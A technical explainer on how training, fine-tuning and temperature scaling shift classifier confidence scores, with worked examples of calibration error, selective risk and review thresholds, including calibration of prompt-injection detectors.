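# Miscalibrated confidence in fine-tuned and merged classifiers, and what it does to confidence-based review

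## Confidence scores, calibration and review thresholds

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" or "wanted" for an email, one of forty diagnoses for a skin photograph, or "harmless" or "harmful" for a chatbot request. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and along with the category they output a number between 0 and 1, the confidence, which looks like the probability that the answer is right. Many organisations use this number to decide which cases to review. They accept the classifier's answer when confidence is high, and send the case to a person or a slower and more expensive program when it is low. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example, in which a diagnosis network should hand control to a doctor when its confidence is low.

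A review threshold works only as long as the confidence scores keep their meaning, and the people who maintain classifiers often change them. They fine-tune classifiers, training an already trained model further on new data, usually a smaller set closer to the job at hand. They also use model merging, which combines the weights (the learned numbers inside a network) of several trained models into one model without retraining, often by adding up task vectors. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and before it. And they update large models that have probes attached. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads another model's internal activations, the intermediate values that model computes to produce an output. Any of these changes can shift the confidence scores while leaving accuracy almost the same.

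### From features to a confidence score

The layers of a neural network turn an input, step by step, into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer, the classification head, turns the features into one score per class. For each class $k$ it stores a weight for every feature and a constant; it multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds the constant. The result is the logit $z_k$, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

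$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.67.

With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap $d$ between the higher logit and the lower one. The odds in favour of the predicted class are $e^d$ to 1, so the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-d})$. A confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of ln 9, about 2.2.

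Softmax produces positive numbers that sum to one even for an untrained network, so its outputs are probabilities only in the arithmetical sense. Whether predictions scored 0.9 are correct nine times in ten depends on the network and the cases it is given, and someone has to check this against labelled data.

The simplest review rule sets one review threshold, say 0.90. The system decides alone if its confidence is at or above the threshold and sends the case for review otherwise. Detectors usually apply the threshold to the probability of one class, such as "attack", and flag any input that scores above it. A system can also use two cut-offs. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studies a gate against prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in the material an AI application reads to redirect the application. The gate allows text with a low attack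 score, blocks text with a high one and defers everything in between to a slower reviewer.

### Calibration and its measures

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy. If it gives 100 predictions a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 of them should be right. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

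where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. An overconfident classifier has a confidence higher than the accuracy it achieves, an underconfident one a lower confidence. The condition makes a promise about groups only. As Torabian and Urner (2024), in *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability*, point out, a score of 0.7 from a calibrated model does not imply that 70% of the cases resembling this one are positive. It implies that 70% of all the cases with that score are, and a user generally has no idea which cases those might be.

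Analysts use a reliability diagram to see how far a classifier is from being calibrated. They sort test cases into bins by confidence, compute the accuracy in each bin and plot accuracy against confidence. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal and an overconfident one runs below it. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, plot accuracy minus confidence instead, so underconfidence appears above zero and overconfidence below. The usual diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues warn, so a large gap may come from only a few cases.

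Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one figure. With $M$ bins and $n$ cases, where $B_m$ is the set of cases in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each confidence bin, weighted by the bin's share of the cases. Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested had an ECE between 4% and 10% before any correction.

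Average calibration error over all cases is a poor guide to calibration near a review threshold. For example, a hypothetical classifier with a review threshold of 0.90 might decide 8,000 of 10,000 test cases alone. Of these, 7,500 score above 0.95, with an average of 0.99, and 99% are right. The other 500 score between 0.90 and 0.95, with an average of 0.92, but only 62% are right. Scores below the threshold are perfectly calibrated. The one miscalibrated band holds 5% of all cases and has a gap of 0.30 between average score and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, which most engineers would consider good. An operator who takes the scores at face value expects 115 errors among the automatic decisions, 75 from the upper group and 40 from the band, but the band produces 190 errors, bringing the total to 265.

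Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that the average gap inside a band of scores can be as large as the overall calibration error divided by the share of cases in that band. Here that is 0.015/0.05 = 0.30, so the gap in the invented example is as large as the bound allows. They propose Cutoff Calibration Error, which measures miscalibration over the worst interval of scores, because they argue that most practical decisions depend on whether a probability exceeds some cutoff. They also prove that somebody who acts on the raw score at a threshold loses at most the ECE compared with the best rule based on the same score. But that loss is also an average over all cases. The 150 surplus errors in the example are only 1.5% of the 10,000 cases, yet they more than double the number of errors nobody reviews.

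A cruder safeguard is the maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.30 in the example. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical models that handle images and text, reports MCE next to ECE because ECE can hide overconfidence in one region and underconfidence in another. MCE is noisy, since a bin with only a few cases can determine its value.

Pooling different kinds of input hides errors in much the same way. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability, as a detector of misbehaviour by AI systems on 31 benchmarks. Its ECE is 0.047 when all the benchmarks are pooled, but the median ECE within a single benchmark is 0.168. A perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of 0.074 by chance alone on benchmarks of that size. Jev's average score differs from the actual share of positives in a benchmark by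 a median of 0.125. Presumably it is too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, and these errors cancel in the pooled figure. An operator whose traffic resembles a single benchmark would typically see an ECE closer to 0.168 than to 0.047.

### How the bins change the figure

The ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall. Suppose all 7,500 of the invented classifier's high-scoring cases are right, instead of 99% of them. With bins 0.05 wide, the faulty band adds 0.015 to the ECE and the slightly underconfident top bin adds 0.0075, for a total of 0.0225. With bins 0.1 wide, both groups land in the same bin, where the underconfidence of one partly offsets the overconfidence of the other. The ECE falls to 0.0075, a third of its previous value, for the same classifier and cases.

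Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, list this cancellation among several defects of ECE. Another is that networks give most of their predictions a confidence near 1, so one or two bins usually supply most of the total. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, they tested histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its bin, and a variant that does this separately for each class. The plain version had the lower ECE (0.0070 against 0.0132), but the variant had the lower error when they computed it separately for each class (0.0189 against 0.0212).

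Binning can make a model's calibration error look smaller or larger than it is, depending on the amount of data. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data the binned error never exceeds the true one, and they construct a case where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, they found that a recalibrated network's calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

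Small test sets can instead make ECE too high. Chance moves each bin's accuracy slightly away from its confidence, and because the formula ignores signs, these deviations add up rather than cancel. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with realistic scores and drew 200 cases at a time. ECE with the customary 15 equal-width bins was repeatedly large, even though the true error was zero. Bins with equal numbers of cases did better. In the paper's simulations, it took more than 10,000 cases to detect a miscalibration of 2%, and with fewer than 500 cases only a miscalibration above 10% could be detected reliably. So a team that re-checks its classifier on 300 labelled cases after an update can't conclude much from an ECE of 0.04. *V-ECE* (2026) fits an ordinary classification algorithm to the scores instead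 of using bins, but the estimate then depends on how good that algorithm is.

The Brier score, which Brier (1950) described for weather forecasters in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, needs no bins. For a yes-or-no event, it is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it does not, and lower is better. Kumar and colleagues describe the score as the sum of the squared calibration error and a "sharpness" term, which reflects how well the forecasts separate the cases. A better Brier score may come from either component, and the source of the improvement cannot be identified from the score alone.

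Calibration is easy to achieve without separating the classes, but it is then of little use. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the overall class frequencies can reach an ECE of zero, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes. On a set of half dogs and half cats, a constant 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Torabian and Urner contrast this with a predictor that scores every positive case slightly above 0.5 and every negative case slightly below. If the two scores are 0.51 and 0.49, a cut at 0.5 classifies every case correctly. But the Brier score is 0.24, barely better than the constant's, and the ECE is 0.49, because the confidence is always 0.51 and the accuracy is 100%. A review rule with a threshold of 0.90 would send every case to a person, even though the classifier labels them all correctly.

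### What happens at the threshold

Coverage is the share of cases the system decides without review. Selective risk is the error rate among exactly those cases:

$$\text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{errors with confidence} \ge \tau}{\text{cases with confidence} \ge \tau}$$

Raising the threshold $\tau$ lowers coverage and, if the scores are good, also lowers risk. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a classifier's performance by its risk-coverage curve, on which each threshold corresponds to a point. An operator can set a maximum risk and maximize coverage, or set the coverage and minimize risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats these as separate problems. For medical uses, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the chance of a "silent"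 failure, an error in a case that the system has accepted. In *Just Ask Jev*, cutting coverage to 50% by keeping the decisions with scores furthest from 0.5 raised median accuracy from 0.793 to 0.933, which lowered the error rate from about 21% to about 7%.

Detectors need another vocabulary, because their two kinds of error differ. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags at its threshold, and the detection rate is the share of harmful ones. Together they make up the detector's operating point. AUROC, in contrast, involves no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one: 0.5 for a coin toss, 1 for perfect separation. (Analysts also use it on confidence scores, with right answers as positives and wrong ones as negatives, to ask whether errors collect at the bottom of the scale.)

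A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable operating point. In prompt-injection tests by Lan and colleagues, GPT-5.5, a general-purpose language model used as a judge of how likely each text was to be an attack, reached an AUROC of 0.897 against Jev's 0.871. With each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, Jev detects more attacks than the judge, 12.5% against 8.4%, but both rates are very low. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge finds 83% of attacks and flags 13% of harmless texts, while Jev finds 35% and flags just under 5%, so an operator would get very different results from two detectors with similar AUROCs. The test mixture was artificial, with 88% attacks, and the figures come without confidence intervals, so they are weak evidence for choosing between the products.

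### Three separate questions

After a classifier has been fine-tuned, merged or updated, its score needs three checks. ECE and reliability diagrams show whether the score is a true probability. AUROC measures how well the score still ranks cases, with likely errors below likely successes, or harmless inputs below harmful ones. Checking whether the threshold still produces the rate it was set for, such as a review load of 20% or a false-positive rate of 1%, requires running it on fresh cases and counting.

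A score can do well on one of calibration, ranking and review rate and badly on another. Lan and colleagues also tested Llama Prompt Guard 2, a pair of small classifiers built to detect prompt injection. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single fitted number, reduced the larger classifier's ECE from 0.821 to 0.571 and its Brier score from 0.817 to 0.439. Its AUROC stayed at 0.757 because the division does not change the order of the scores. An operator can also get the intended review rate from a badly calibrated score by testing thresholds on labelled cases, even though a score of 0.90 does not mean that nine in ten such predictions are correct. A perfectly calibrated score can still give the wrong review rate if this month's cases are harder than last month's and more of them fall below the threshold.

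*Just Ask Jev* reports the same separation between ranking and threshold placement in an unaltered detector. The detector's median AUROC within a benchmark was 0.905, so it ranked cases well, but 0.5 was the wrong threshold for many benchmarks. Fitting the threshold to labelled cases raised the median F1 score from 0.706 to 0.822. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positives flagged.

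*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), on models that label images pixel by pixel, accordingly recommends reporting calibration and review quality side by side. A calibrated classifier makes four errors in every ten cases it scores 0.6 and one in every hundred it scores 0.99, so its errors are concentrated where its confidence is low, as review requires. The paper's argument that calibration and review quality conflict, because a low ECE requires errors to be spread evenly over the bins, therefore seems wrong. However, rescaling scores to improve calibration does not improve the order in which cases reach the reviewer.

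Torabian and Urner prove that a score equals the true probability of each individual case if and only if it is calibrated and orders all cases strictly by their true probability. Poor ranking is the most serious of the failures because no threshold can correct it. Before any rescaling, the attacks that the larger Prompt Guard model missed had an average attack score of 0.0107, so its average confidence that they were harmless was almost 99%. At most about one in nine of them can have scored 0.10 or more, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.90 or less. A reviewer who sees only cases with confidence below 0.90 would never see the rest.

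### Two worked examples

Consider a hypothetical two-class classifier with a review threshold of 0.90, and suppose some change doubles every logit. The gap $d$ between the two logits becomes $2d$, so a case now passes without review if $2d \ge \ln 9$, which means $d \ge \ln 3$, or odds of 3 to 1. Every case that used to score 0.75 or more now passes. If the old scores were calibrated, cases at the lower edge are wrong one time in four, but their new score of 0.90 implies one time in ten. If the change halves every logit instead, a case passes only if $d \ge 2 \ln 9 = \ln 81$, which corresponds to an old score of about 0.988. Cases that used to score 0.95 now go to a reviewer.

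Neither version changes any prediction, because the higher logit stays higher. Accuracy is therefore identical, and so is the order of the cases by confidence. With more than two classes, that order can change. Suppose that in one case the runner-up's logit is 1 below the leading class's and the third class has negligible probability, while in another case the other two classes both have logits 1.6 below the leading class's. The confidences are 0.73 and 0.71. Doubling the logits raises them to 0.88 and 0.92, so the second case now ranks above the first.

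The second example shows what such a shift does to a review queue. A classifier handles 10,000 cases and gets 640 wrong, an accuracy of 93.6%. Its threshold initially sends 2,000 cases to review, and the reviewers catch the 400 errors among them. Its confidence scores then rise, but the ranking of cases stays the same. Only the 500 lowest-scoring of the original 2,000 cases remain below the threshold, and they contain 160 errors.

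| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before review | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Cases sent to review | 2,000 | 500 |
| Coverage | 80% | 95% |
| Errors caught | 400 | 160 |
| Errors nobody sees | 240 | 480 |
| Selective risk | 3.0% | 5.1% |

The number of unseen errors has doubled. A dashboard that tracks accuracy or AUROC doesn't show the increase, and the 1,500 cases that moved above the threshold, 240 of them wrong, look like any other confident decisions. The review queue is a quarter of its old length, and 32% of its cases are errors, up from 20%, so reviewers who notice the change will wrongly think that the system has become better at picking out the cases that need them.

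## Image classifiers trained until they are almost certain

Engineers rarely double a classifier's logits on purpose, but ordinary training can have nearly the same effect. Guo and colleagues documented this in image classifiers in 2017. They note that in 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues compared an old design with a newer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. LeNet, a network with five layers, got 44.9% of the test images wrong and had an ECE of 4.9%. A ResNet with 110 layers got 27.8% wrong, but its ECE was 16.5%, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

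### Why the logits keep growing

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how bad its predictions on the training examples are. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, also known as negative log-likelihood. For a single example, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 0.105 at 0.9 and 0.010 at 0.99. It reaches zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which softmax cannot produce from finite logits.

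Early in training, the loss falls mainly because the network classifies more examples correctly. A large network eventually gets almost every training example right, but the loss can still fall if the logits grow. With two classes and a gap $d$ between the logits, the loss on a correctly classified example is $\ln(1+e^{-d})$, which shrinks as $d$ grows but never reaches zero. Multiplying every parameter in the classification head by 1.1 makes every logit 10% larger and lowers the loss on every training example the network already gets right. Training therefore keeps increasing the logits after it has stopped correcting errors.

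This growth in the logits increases the loss on new cases that the classifier gets wrong. A wrong prediction with gap $d$ has a loss of $\ln(1+e^{d})$, which is close to $d$ when $d$ is large, so doubling the logits roughly doubles the loss on a confident error. Suppose a two-class classifier has a gap of ln 9 on every case, which gives a confidence of 0.90. It is right on all its training examples and on 90% of a held-out set of labelled cases not used in training. More training then doubles the gap and makes the classifier slightly more accurate.

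| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.988 |
| Loss on training examples | 0.105 | 0.012 |
| Accuracy on held-out cases | 90% | 92% |
| Loss on held-out cases | 0.325 | 0.364 |
| ECE on held-out cases | 0 | 0.068 |

The later version makes fewer errors, but each one costs 4.41 instead of 2.30, so the held-out loss rises while the held-out accuracy improves.

Guo and colleagues saw this pattern in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. After 250 epochs (passes through the training data), they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, to a tenth. Test error and test loss both dropped immediately. Test loss then began to climb while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%, so the two reached their lowest values at different points in the run. They describe this as overfitting (fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones) that appears in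 the probabilities and not in the number of errors.

### Depth, width and weight decay

They also varied the network design, again on CIFAR-100, to see which choices went with poor calibration. In one test they fixed the number of filters, the small pattern detectors in each layer, at 64 and made the ResNet deeper. In another they fixed the depth at 14 layers and added filters. ECE rose substantially in both tests, even though the larger networks tended to make fewer errors. A third test varied weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero during training, in a 110-layer ResNet. ECE kept falling as they increased the penalty, well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. That fits the mechanism, since smaller weights generally produce smaller logits. The best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier models.

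The paper plots these three results as curves without giving their values. Its main table lists the ECE of other networks on CIFAR-100, including 10.4% for a 40-layer DenseNet and 15.0% for a 32-layer Wide ResNet, compared with 4.9% for LeNet. On the easier CIFAR-10, ECE was 3.0% for LeNet and 4.6% for the 110-layer ResNet. These networks differ in much more than size, so the table is only weak evidence for the curves. Batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal activations to make training more stable, was also associated with worse calibration in a six-layer network, although accuracy improved slightly.

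Guo and colleagues write that they cannot claim causality for any of this. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Bai and colleagues showed analytically that overconfidence does not come only from a network having more parameters than its data require.

### Temperature scaling

If the logits are simply too large, dividing them should help. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

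$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the confidence $\hat{q}$ unchanged. Larger values flatten the probabilities, and as $T$ grows without limit, the probability of each of the $K$ classes approaches $1/K$. Values below 1 sharpen the probabilities, and as $T$ approaches zero, the confidence approaches 1.

To find $T$, an engineer leaves the network's weights alone, runs the network on held-out labelled cases and stores the logits. The best temperature is the one that minimises the cross-entropy loss on those cases, which *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) writes out as

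$$\min_{T>0}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_{i,j}/T}}$$

where $z_{i,j}$ is the logit of class $j$ in case $i$ and $y_i$ is the true class. Only one number is unknown, so the search takes a fraction of a second. The training examples cannot replace the held-out ones. If the network classifies all of them correctly, the loss on them keeps falling as $T$ shrinks, and the fit would make the network even more confident.

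In the invented example, the later classifier has a gap of 4.39 on every case and is right 92% of the time. The fit gives $T = 1.80$, which reduces the gap to 2.44 and the confidence to 0.92. The held-out loss falls from 0.364 to 0.279, below the earlier version's 0.325. So the extra training improved the classifier, and only the scale of its logits was wrong.

Gaps in real data vary from case to case, and a single number cannot correct every band of scores. Guo and colleagues derive the condition that the best temperature satisfies: the average logit of the true class must equal the average of all the logits, weighted by the new probabilities. With two classes this reduces to

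$$\sum_i d_i\,(c_i - \hat{q}_i) = 0$$

where $d_i$ is the gap in case $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\hat{q}_i$ is the new confidence. Overconfidence on some cases can therefore cancel underconfidence on others, and cases with large gaps count most. The condition puts no special weight on cases near a review threshold.

Like the doubling and halving in the earlier worked example, the division doesn't change which logit is highest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. This doesn't establish whether the correction helps reviewers.

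Guo and colleagues measured ECE with 15 bins before and after the correction. The Birds and Cars networks are fine-tuned versions of networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

| Data | Network | Training examples | Test error | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 45,000 | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 45,000 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
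| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 1.3 million | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Birds, 200 species | ResNet, 50 layers | 5,994 | 22.54% | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| Cars, 196 models | ResNet, 50 layers | 8,041 | 14.28% | 4.30% | 2.35% |
| Reuters news, 8 topics | Averaging network, 3 layers | 4,388 | 2.97% | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The Reuters classifier was already nearly calibrated, so there was little to correct. More flexible methods often did worse than temperature scaling. Matrix scaling replaces temperature scaling's single number with a full table of weights and a constant for each class, which for CIFAR-100 means fitting 10,100 numbers on 5,000 images. It left the 110-layer ResNet with an ECE of 25.49%, worse than no correction. Vector scaling, which fits one factor and one constant per class, produced nearly the same factor for every class, which is good evidence that most of the miscalibration in these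 networks was a single error of scale. On a set of film reviews with five sentiment grades, however, temperature scaling cut ECE from 6.71% to 2.56% but raised MCE from 27.85% to 44.75%, though MCE is noisy with only 2,210 test reviews.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective correction after training. For two-class problems, it also describes a more flexible method, Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another. Temperature scaling only divides the logit, so it can never move a score across 0.5, and a detector that scores most attacks as harmless will do so at any temperature. Platt scaling's added constant can shift all the scores towards "attack". Both methods need trustworthy labels, and *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that they assume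 each held-out case has one correct answer. If three doctors call a lesion benign and two call it malignant, a fit on the majority label treats "benign" as the one correct answer.

### Pre-training and newer architectures

Later work showed that the overconfidence of large networks can be reduced. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) tested pre-training, in which a network first trains on a large general dataset and is then fine-tuned on the task itself. It compared 40-layer Wide ResNets trained from scratch with networks of the same design pre-trained on small versions of ImageNet photographs. The main measure was the root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them and so gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. Pre-training lowered this error from 6.4% to 2.9%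 on CIFAR-10, from 13.3% to 3.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 8.5% to 4.2% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 200 classes. Pre-training on photographs of places instead gave 3.1% on CIFAR-10, so the choice of pre-training data made little difference.

The comparison doesn't isolate pre-training, however. The networks without it trained for 100 epochs on the target data, while the pre-trained ones needed only 10 epochs of fine-tuning on the CIFAR sets and 20 on Tiny ImageNet, at a low learning rate. Part of the improvement may come from the shorter training, which gives the logits less time to grow.

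In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BiT networks, a ResNet design, on ImageNet after pre-training on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smallest network's ECE was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively, so the amount of pre-training data made almost no difference. When they varied the length of pre-training separately, longer pre-training made the networks more accurate and worse calibrated, as the logit mechanism would suggest.

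Across 180 models from 16 families, Minderer and colleagues found that network design mattered more. The best-calibrated families were MLP-Mixer and the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them with an architecture first built for language. Neither uses convolutions, the sliding filters that ResNets rely on. Within most families, larger networks still had somewhat higher calibration error, but they were also more accurate. These results depend on careful measurement, since among the BiT networks the number of bins determined whether the relation between ECE and test error was positive or negative.

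*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six pre-trained image classifiers on ImageNet and found that the three most recent designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling cut the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively, so most of ConvNeXt's error was again one of scale, but with confidence too low instead of too high.

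Hekler and colleagues did not test for causes, but they list network design, pre-training data and training techniques as candidates. Label smoothing, a training technique, could plausibly have this effect because it sets the target for the true class slightly below 1, so ever larger logits no longer lower the loss. With only one network per design, the study can't separate these explanations. It does show that an engineer has to measure the direction of the error rather than assume it.

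### A temperature fitted before the data change

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out cases and the later ones come from the same source. Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when they don't in 2019. According to Minderer and colleagues' summary of the results, accuracy and calibration both get worse as the data differ more from the training data, and a method that improves calibration on the original data does not necessarily improve it on the shifted data.

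In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models pre-trained on large text collections. They fine-tuned each model on three classification tasks, fitted a temperature on held-out cases from the same dataset, and applied the model to a related but different dataset. On the original datasets, RoBERTa had an ECE of 1.8% to 2.3% before scaling and under 0.9% after. The researchers also worked out which temperature would have suited the new data.

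| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on → applied to | Fitted temperature | Best temperature for the new data | ECE on the new data, unscaled | ECE on the new data, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 1.16 | 1.25 | 3.62% | 1.46% |
| Quora → Twitter (do two texts mean the same?) | 1.39 | 2.79 | 9.55% | 7.86% |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG (which of four endings fits?) | 1.10 | 2.77 | 11.93% | 11.22% |

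On MNLI the old temperature was nearly right, so the correction still worked. HellaSWAG's designers chose its endings to mislead language models, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 82% on SWAG to 42% there. The old temperature removed almost none of the calibration error on HellaSWAG, and BERT's ECE rose slightly, from 12.62% to 12.83%. An outdated temperature can put a case on the wrong side of a review threshold. For example, a two-class classifier that needs a temperature of 2.77 but still uses 1.10 gives a score of 0.90 to a case that should score about 0.71.

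A shift in the data raises a network's confidence relative to its accuracy, so a temperature fitted on the old data at least moves an overconfident network in the right direction. For an underconfident network, the fitted temperature is below 1 and raises confidence, and the shift then raises it further relative to accuracy. Hekler and colleagues saw this kind of damage when they fitted corrections on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied them to versions with blur, noise, fog and similar corruptions at five levels of severity. For EVA, temperature scaling increased ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level and by 0.034 at the fifth. Without the correction, the newest networks became better calibrated as the images got worse, because the rise in relative confidence offset their initial underconfidence. ResNet and the older Vision Transformer benefited more consistently from a correction fitted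 on the original data.

### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

Fine-tuning also pushes the logits to grow, but with far fewer examples. The Birds network had about 30 training images per species, compared with about 1,300 per class for ImageNet. A network that starts from good features can quickly learn to classify a set this small, and further training then mostly enlarges the logits.

*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) splits the problem into two parts:

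$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \left|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\right|$$

The inequality holds for any classifier, and it is useful because the first term can be tiny while the second is large. A fine-tuned classifier that is right on every training example with a confidence of 0.999 has a training ECE of 0.001. If it is right on 85% of new cases with the same confidence, its test ECE is 0.149, which the engineer could not detect from the training figures.

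The networks that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned give some support to this worry. The fine-tuned Birds network and the 152-layer ImageNet network had almost the same test error, 22.5% and 22.3%, but their ECEs were 9.2% and 5.5%. The Birds network was also shallower, which by Guo and colleagues' own findings should have helped its calibration. But small datasets don't fully explain overconfidence. A classifier with a confidence of 1 on every case has an ECE equal to its error rate, so the ratio of ECE to error shows roughly how close an overconfident classifier is to constant certainty. The ratio is 41% for Birds and 30% for Cars, but 74% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, which had 4,500 images per class and no pre-training. The time a network spends training after it has fitted its examples probably matters as much as the number of examples. The good results of Hendrycks and colleagues after 10 epochs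 of fine-tuning are consistent with this.

The recent underconfidence may not persist after fine-tuning either. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the designs on medical image datasets ranging from 780 breast ultrasound scans to about 109,000 retinal scans. They first trained only a new classification head, then the whole network, with smaller adjustments in the early layers. On skin photographs with added corruptions, ECE rose along with the error rate for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE on ImageNet had fallen as the images got worse. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the robustness came from extensive pre-training on similar images, not from the designs. Temperature scaling worked about as well on skin photographs as on ordinary photographs, but it helped less with breast scans, retinal scans and chest X-rays.

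How engineers choose which version of a network to keep can add to the overconfidence. A team that saves the version with the fewest held-out errors may pick one from the part of training where accuracy is still improving but the probabilities are already getting worse, as in the CIFAR-100 run. A temperature can correct this only if it is fitted to that version. In the run that Guo and colleagues plot, the best temperature rose throughout training. Suppose the team in the invented example keeps its temperature of 1.80 and fine-tunes once more, and the logits grow by a quarter while accuracy stays at 92%. The confidence rises from 0.92 to 0.955. With a review threshold of 0.95, this last round of training takes the team from reviewing every case to reviewing none.

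## Language models fine-tuned as classifiers

A language model is a network that learns to predict missing or upcoming words from large collections of text. Engineers fine-tune these models to sort text into classes or to write translations and answers. Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and Cheung (2026), in *Confident in a Confidence Score*, measured how fine-tuning affects confidence scores for written output. They fine-tuned each of six language models, from the small BART Base to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, on English-to-Afrikaans translation, question answering and school maths. For every model and task they computed 12 confidence scores before and after fine-tuning, which gives 216 combinations of score, dataset and model. They repeated the runs with three random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples.

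A written answer has no fixed list of classes, so its confidence score is not a class probability. Some scores average the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) it wrote. Others measure how far several outputs for the same input agree. An operator can set a review threshold on either kind.

The Prediction-Rejection Ratio (PRR), which Flores and colleagues use as their measure of calibration, actually measures ranking. They discard outputs one at a time, starting with the least confident, and record the average quality of those that remain. The area under the resulting curve, $A_{\text{score}}$, goes into

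$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

where $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the area for an ideal score that discards the worst outputs first, and $A_{\text{random}}$ is the area for discarding at random. A PRR of 1 matches the ideal order, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

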